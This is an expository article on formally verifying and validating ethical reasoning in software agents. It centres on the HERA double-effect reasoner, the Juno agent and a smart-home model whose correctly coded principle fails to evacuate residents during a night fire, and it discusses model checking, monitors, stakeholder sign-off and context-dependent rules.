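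NatBDI, a system described in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, uses a language model to help select plans that developers write in a restricted form of English. The model judges whether the agent's beliefs imply a plan's guard. AJPF could in principle treat each judgement as an input that may be true or false, and check how the agent chooses among the remaining plans. A wrong judgement could still remove the least unethical plan before the agent compares the options. If a language model also ranked the plans, the agent's code would contain no selection rule for AJPF to check.

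A monitor can still check the agent's actions, however the agent chooses them. In an example from *Agents as Software* (2026), an agent tries to refund a customer without confirming that the shop has received the returned goods. The monitor blocks the refund, and the agent makes a new plan that starts by checking for the return. This monitor can prevent a mistake because it acts before the agent does, but it enforces a simple rule, that a certain fact must be established first. To enforce a ranking of harms, a monitor would also need information about the other available plans and the harm each would do.

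## Can faithful code carry out the wrong rules?

An agent with true beliefs and correct code can still do something nobody wanted if its rules are wrong. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart-home agent from their own work that would not evacuate its residents when the house caught fire at night. The agent was correctly following a well-known ethical principle.

### A principle about doing harm

The principle of double effect concerns actions that do both good and harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result, even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result. For example, the principle can permit a doctor to give a dying patient enough morphine to stop the pain, knowing that it may shorten the patient's life, but not to stop the pain by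 killing the patient. The harm must also be in proportion to the good. The entry quotes Thomas Aquinas, who thought self-defence lawful unless it used more violence than necessary.

Bentzen's *The Principle of Double Effect Applied to Ethical Dilemmas* expresses the principle in logic, so that a program can decide whether an action is permissible by checking whether a formula is true. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel included it in HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library described in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017). HERA contains other principles too, such as a utilitarian one that permits only the actions with the highest total utility. Lindner and colleagues argue that more people are likely to accept an action if several principles permit it, and that a robot can hesitate and ask a human when the principles conflict.

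*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) describes the core of HERA as a model checker. This core checks less than AJPF does, because it only tests whether a principle's formula is true in a model of one decision. To check an agent over many decisions, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues reimplemented HERA inside Juno, an agent that AJPF can run, and described it in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021). In each reasoning cycle, Juno updates its beliefs, builds a HERA model of the current decision, and executes one of the actions that the HERA reasoner finds permissible.

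### The house as a model

This is the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher published in 2024, with the notation changed slightly:

```
actions:      turn_lights_on, evacuation_attempt
background:   fire
mechanisms:   lights_on           if turn_lights_on
              people_can_see      if lights_on or daylight
              people_leave_house  if evacuation_attempt
                                     and people_can_see
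              people_are_safe     if people_leave_house
                                     or not danger_in_house
utilities:    lights_on = -1      people_are_safe = 10
intentions:   turn_lights_on      -> lights_on
              evacuation_attempt  -> people_leave_house
```

The background facts describe the current situation. The mechanisms determine which consequences follow from the facts and the chosen actions. Each "if" in them also means "only if". A utility is a number for how good or bad something is, and the −1 for having the lights on represents the electricity they use. The intentions list what each action is meant to achieve.

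The printed model has no mechanism for danger in the house, but Dennis's 2021 slides have one, in which fire causes it. If everything without a listed utility counts as 0, the agent has these options during a fire at night:

| Option | What happens | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Do neither | Residents stay in danger | 0 |
| Turn on the lights only | Residents can see but stay in danger | −1 |
| Attempt an evacuation only | Nobody can see the way out | 0 |
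| Do both | Residents leave and are safe | 9 |

A utilitarian agent would do both. Under double effect, the agent also has to consider what causes what, and HERA uses a "but-for" test to determine this. One event is a but-for cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. To test whether the lights being on causes the residents to be safe, the reasoner starts from the last row of the table and sets `lights_on` to false, ignoring the mechanism that would make it true. There is no daylight, so people can't see and the evacuation attempt fails. Nobody leaves and the residents are not safe, so the lights being on is a cause of their safety.

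### Five conditions

The principle of double effect permits an action only if it meets all five of HERA's conditions. The option of turning on the lights and evacuating is naturally read as having the intentions of both actions.

| Condition | In the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action itself is not bad | Neither action has a utility of its own | Holds |
| 2. No intended consequence is bad | `lights_on` is an intended consequence, at −1 | **Fails** |
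| 3. Some intended consequence is good | `people_leave_house` is 0 and `lights_on` is −1 | **Fails** |
| 4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one | `lights_on`, at −1, causes `people_are_safe`, at 10 | **Fails** |
| 5. The total utility is positive | 10 − 1 = 9 | Holds |

The other three options fail the fifth condition because none has a total above 0. With no permissible action left, the 2021 version of Juno selects a default action, `do_nothing`. The reasoner never checks whether doing nothing is permissible. In the original HERA, Lindner and colleagues consider double effect inapplicable to refraining, since refraining has no direct consequences in their models.

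Dennis and Fisher blame the fourth condition. They write that they had not fully understood the principle or realised that the small cost of the lights would count as a bad means to a good end. In their printed model, the second and third conditions fail too. The third would fail even in daylight, when the house doesn't need the lights, because leaving the house has no positive utility. The printed model is a simplified version of the one in the public mcapl repository, and may have lost something, such as an intention to make people safe.

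*A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, gives an earlier explanation, in which the problem lies in the second condition instead. Dennis describes the same house and says that double effect rules out actions with harmful intended consequences. As a remedy, she suggests that the model could treat the use of electricity as either unintended or not harmful.

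The fourth condition also creates problems when there is no fire. Dennis's slides assign a utility of 2 to being able to see in some contexts. Turning on the lights on a dark evening would then use a bad consequence (−1) as a means to a good one (2), so the principle would forbid it. The agent still couldn't turn them on if the bad consequence had a utility of −0.001 and the residents' safety had a utility of a million, because this condition doesn't depend on the size of the utilities.

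But the condition works as its designers intended in another of HERA's examples. A care robot wants an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise, so it falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. His false belief (−1) motivates him to exercise, which makes him healthy (5). HERA forbids the lie under double effect because the false belief is a means to his health. This chain has the same form as the one from the lights to the residents' safety: a small harm, two neutral steps and a larger good. The reasoner can't permit one and forbid the other, because the false belief and the lit bulb each count only as −1. The Stanford Encyclopedia introduces the principle with serious harms such as a person's death, so the principle seems a poor fit for a household electricity bill.

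### Where to put the cost

Dennis and Fisher tentatively favour modelling resource use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, with the −1 assigned to the electricity. If the reasoner then set `electricity_consumed` to false in the but-for test, the lights would stay on in the model and people could still see, so the electricity would no longer count as a means to their safety.

Each possible change to the printed model affects the three failed conditions differently:

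| Change | No bad intention | Some good intention | No bad means |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Lights being on is unintended | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Lights cost nothing | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Cost moves to the electricity | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Cost moves, and safety is intended | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Only the last version lets the house evacuate. The 2021 paper already contains a similar example model, in which the cost is attached to "electricity consumed" and safety is one of the system's goals. If we treat those goals as intentions and use the 2024 mechanisms, evacuation passes all five conditions. The house's behaviour in a fire therefore depends on a small modelling choice, which two papers with some of the same authors make differently. The utilitarian total is 9 wherever the cost is attached, so a utilitarian agent's behaviour would not reveal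 the difference.

One could object to the repair because a lamp uses electricity in order to shine, not as a result of shining. If the model followed that order, using electricity would again be a bad means. Philosophers have a similar difficulty with double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia lists as the "problem of closeness". People can often describe a harm so that it falls just outside the means. The Juno researchers could not agree on a satisfactory solution, and Dennis and Fisher give this as one reason for leaving the example out of the 2021 paper.

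### Can stakeholders sign off the rules?

This was a failure of validation. The agent obeyed its principle, so a check of the reasoning mechanism would have passed. Dennis and Fisher instead tried to verify that the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or by night. That requirement came from their judgement about fires, not from the principle.

Some researchers think explicit rules make such checks unnecessary, because the people affected, or their representatives, can read the rules and the ranking of values and "sign off" that these match what they want. If the program reasons correctly from what they approved, one could call it correct by construction.

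Dennis and Fisher present the smart home as a counterexample. The model looked straightforward, and they could have put it into plain English for the residents. A resident would probably have agreed that leaving lights on is slightly bad, that being safe is very good, and that one shouldn't use harm as a means to an end. The problem appears only when someone works out what these statements imply together, and the researchers themselves had missed it. They think many people would miss it too, particularly those not trained to work out the logical consequences of such rules.

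A related dispute concerns systems that prove their conclusions. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalises several versions of the doctrine, each stronger than the last. Its method can be used to build an agent that complies with the doctrine or to check an existing one. In a joint paper with Nallur and Dennis, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that when an agent's actions are the conclusions of formal proofs, software can check every step, and formal guarantees follow. Dennis replies that somebody still has to decide what an action's consequences are and which of them count as harmful, and can get this wrong even if every proof is right. All four agree that validation, including testing, consultation and monitoring in use, is currently essential.

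Consultation can also miss people whom the rules affect. In the 2021 paper's ethics statement, Dennis and colleagues ask whom the developers consult and, more importantly, whom they leave out. For example, a landlord could approve a smart home's rules without asking the tenants.

Developers could respond by eliciting people's requirements more rigorously. Dennis and Fisher accept that this may help but say it isn't always possible, partly because an agent's rules may have to change after it enters service.

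### Rules that change with the context

A person has to build HERA's causal models in advance, and the agent can't revise them in new circumstances. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes this as an important concern. Juno partly addresses it by applying sets of changes to a default model. Its designers attach a guard to each set, much like the guard on a BDI plan, and Juno applies the set when its guard is true.

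One example in the 2021 paper is an agent that saves electricity. Every ten minutes it looks for a light that is on and calculates the utility of switching it off. Having the lights off always adds 1. Poor visibility subtracts 10 during the day and evening but nothing at night, when people are asleep.

| Context | Does switching off cause poor visibility? | Utility | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | No | 1 | Switch off |
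| Evening | Yes | 1 − 10 = −9 | Leave on |
| Night | Yes | 1 + 0 = 1 | Switch off |

A context can change utilities, add goals or background facts, and change whether something counts as good or bad for the people affected. It can't change the mechanisms, so the developers would have to make Dennis and Fisher's repair in the default model. But a context could remove the lights' negative utility during a fire. The 2021 case study already does this for leaving the house, which normally has a small negative utility but has a utility of zero in a fire.

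Several contexts can apply at once, as when there is a fire at night. Juno's designers require any two contexts that can overlap to agree on every value they both set, so the order of the updates doesn't matter. This prevents contradictions but can make repairs harder. In one of the paper's examples, the night context gives being awake a utility of −1. Suppose the developers add the obvious mechanism that people must be awake to leave the house. Waking them is then a bad means to their safety, and double effect forbids the evacuation again, even if the lights have no negative utility. A fire context can't reset the value of being awake to 0, because the night context already sets it to −1. The developers would have to rewrite the night guard as "night and no fire".

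### What AJPF checked in Juno

The agent in the case study can turn on the lights, turn on a games console, or evacuate the house. Its contexts cover day and night, fire, noisy children, and a parent who wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. Dennis and colleagues checked one property:

□( **B**(fire) ⇒ ◇**D**(evacuate) )

Here **D** means that the agent has attempted the action, so the property says that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate. AJPF varied which guards were true and explored every sequence of changes between contexts. The property held for a utilitarian agent and for a "Kantian" one. The paper reports no result for double effect and gives no running times or numbers of states.

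The Kantian agent follows a rule, adapted from Immanuel Kant, that if an action uses someone as a means, one of its goals must also benefit them. When the children are noisy, the agent may turn on the console to keep them quiet while a parent wraps presents, because the children benefit from the presents. It may not do so just to let the parent watch television. The utilitarian agent turns on the console in both cases. *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) has an earlier version of this example, in which playing video games is bad for the child and the principle of double effect forbids using the console at all.

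But the Kantian rule only forbids actions and does not rank those it permits. On an ordinary evening, it permits both evacuating the house and turning on the lights. The researchers therefore used the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the permitted actions. The fire property holds for this combination, but the Kantian rule alone could not have guaranteed it.

The property is also fairly weak because it has no deadline and requires only an attempt. In the 2024 model, an agent that attempted an evacuation in the dark would satisfy it, although nobody could see to leave. A stronger property would also require the lights to be on, or people to be able to see, when the agent makes the attempt.

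Dennis and colleagues expect users to change the contexts, for instance if their attitude to screen time changes. Trial and error might be good enough for getting the rules about the games console right, but not the rules about a fire. Some requirements may also come from the law or from society, whatever the user prefers. If a change breaks such a requirement, AJPF can give the user a counterexample, which is a situation where the requirement is broken.

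### Checking values that an agent has learned

An agent might also learn its users' values by observing them. Dennis and Fisher suggest that it could store the ranking of values or set of rules it learns in symbolic form. It could then re-verify itself against standard scenarios while in use and warn someone if the users' preferences seemed contrary to standard ethics. Dennis and Fisher report no system that does this.

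Suppose a utilitarian house notices that its owner always switches the lights off at night, and gradually changes the utility of `lights_on` from −1 to −12. The change looks reasonable on an ordinary night, but in a fire, turning on the lights and evacuating now totals 10 − 12 = −2, while doing nothing totals 0, so the house would do nothing. Running a standard fire scenario with the new values would expose the problem before a real fire. The house could keep its old values until a person had checked the new ones.

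Each of these checks could be small, because a scenario fixes most of the situation. The checks work only if the learned values are explicit. Dennis and Fisher think formal verification may be beyond current methods if an agent learns its ethical behaviour entirely from data, without explicit rules. Developers could still use the scenarios to test such an agent.

### When people disagree about the answer

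Scenario checks need an expected answer, but Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that there is no general agreement on many famous dilemmas, and that small changes in the description change people's judgements. The best-known example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Without an agreed answer, it is hard to see what a property should require.

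They reply that verification is still useful. Checking that the agent follows its chosen theory requires a clear statement of the theory, not agreement about the dilemma. In HERA's models, for example, double effect permits diverting the trolley. Many scenarios are also not dilemmas. Few people would dispute that a house should evacuate in a fire, or that an aircraft making a forced landing should choose an empty field over a public road. The smart home failed in one of these easy cases, and a debate about trolleys would not have exposed the fault.

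*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* reports that the field tends to test its systems with dilemmas. Dilemmas show how principles differ, and Lindner and colleagues chose three principles for HERA partly because the three give different answers in such cases. Easy cases are more useful for validation because a wrong answer is easy to recognize, but researchers share few of them. Nallur and colleagues note that common problems with accepted solutions are scarce, and Dennis describes benchmarks for ethical decisions as small, ad hoc collections.

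Two agents could both evacuate the house and still choose differently in the trolley case, so passing the easy cases doesn't settle the hard ones. For a disputed case, developers can sometimes write a weaker property, for example that the agent may choose either of two options but never a third that everyone rejects. They could also require the agent to ask a person when there is time.
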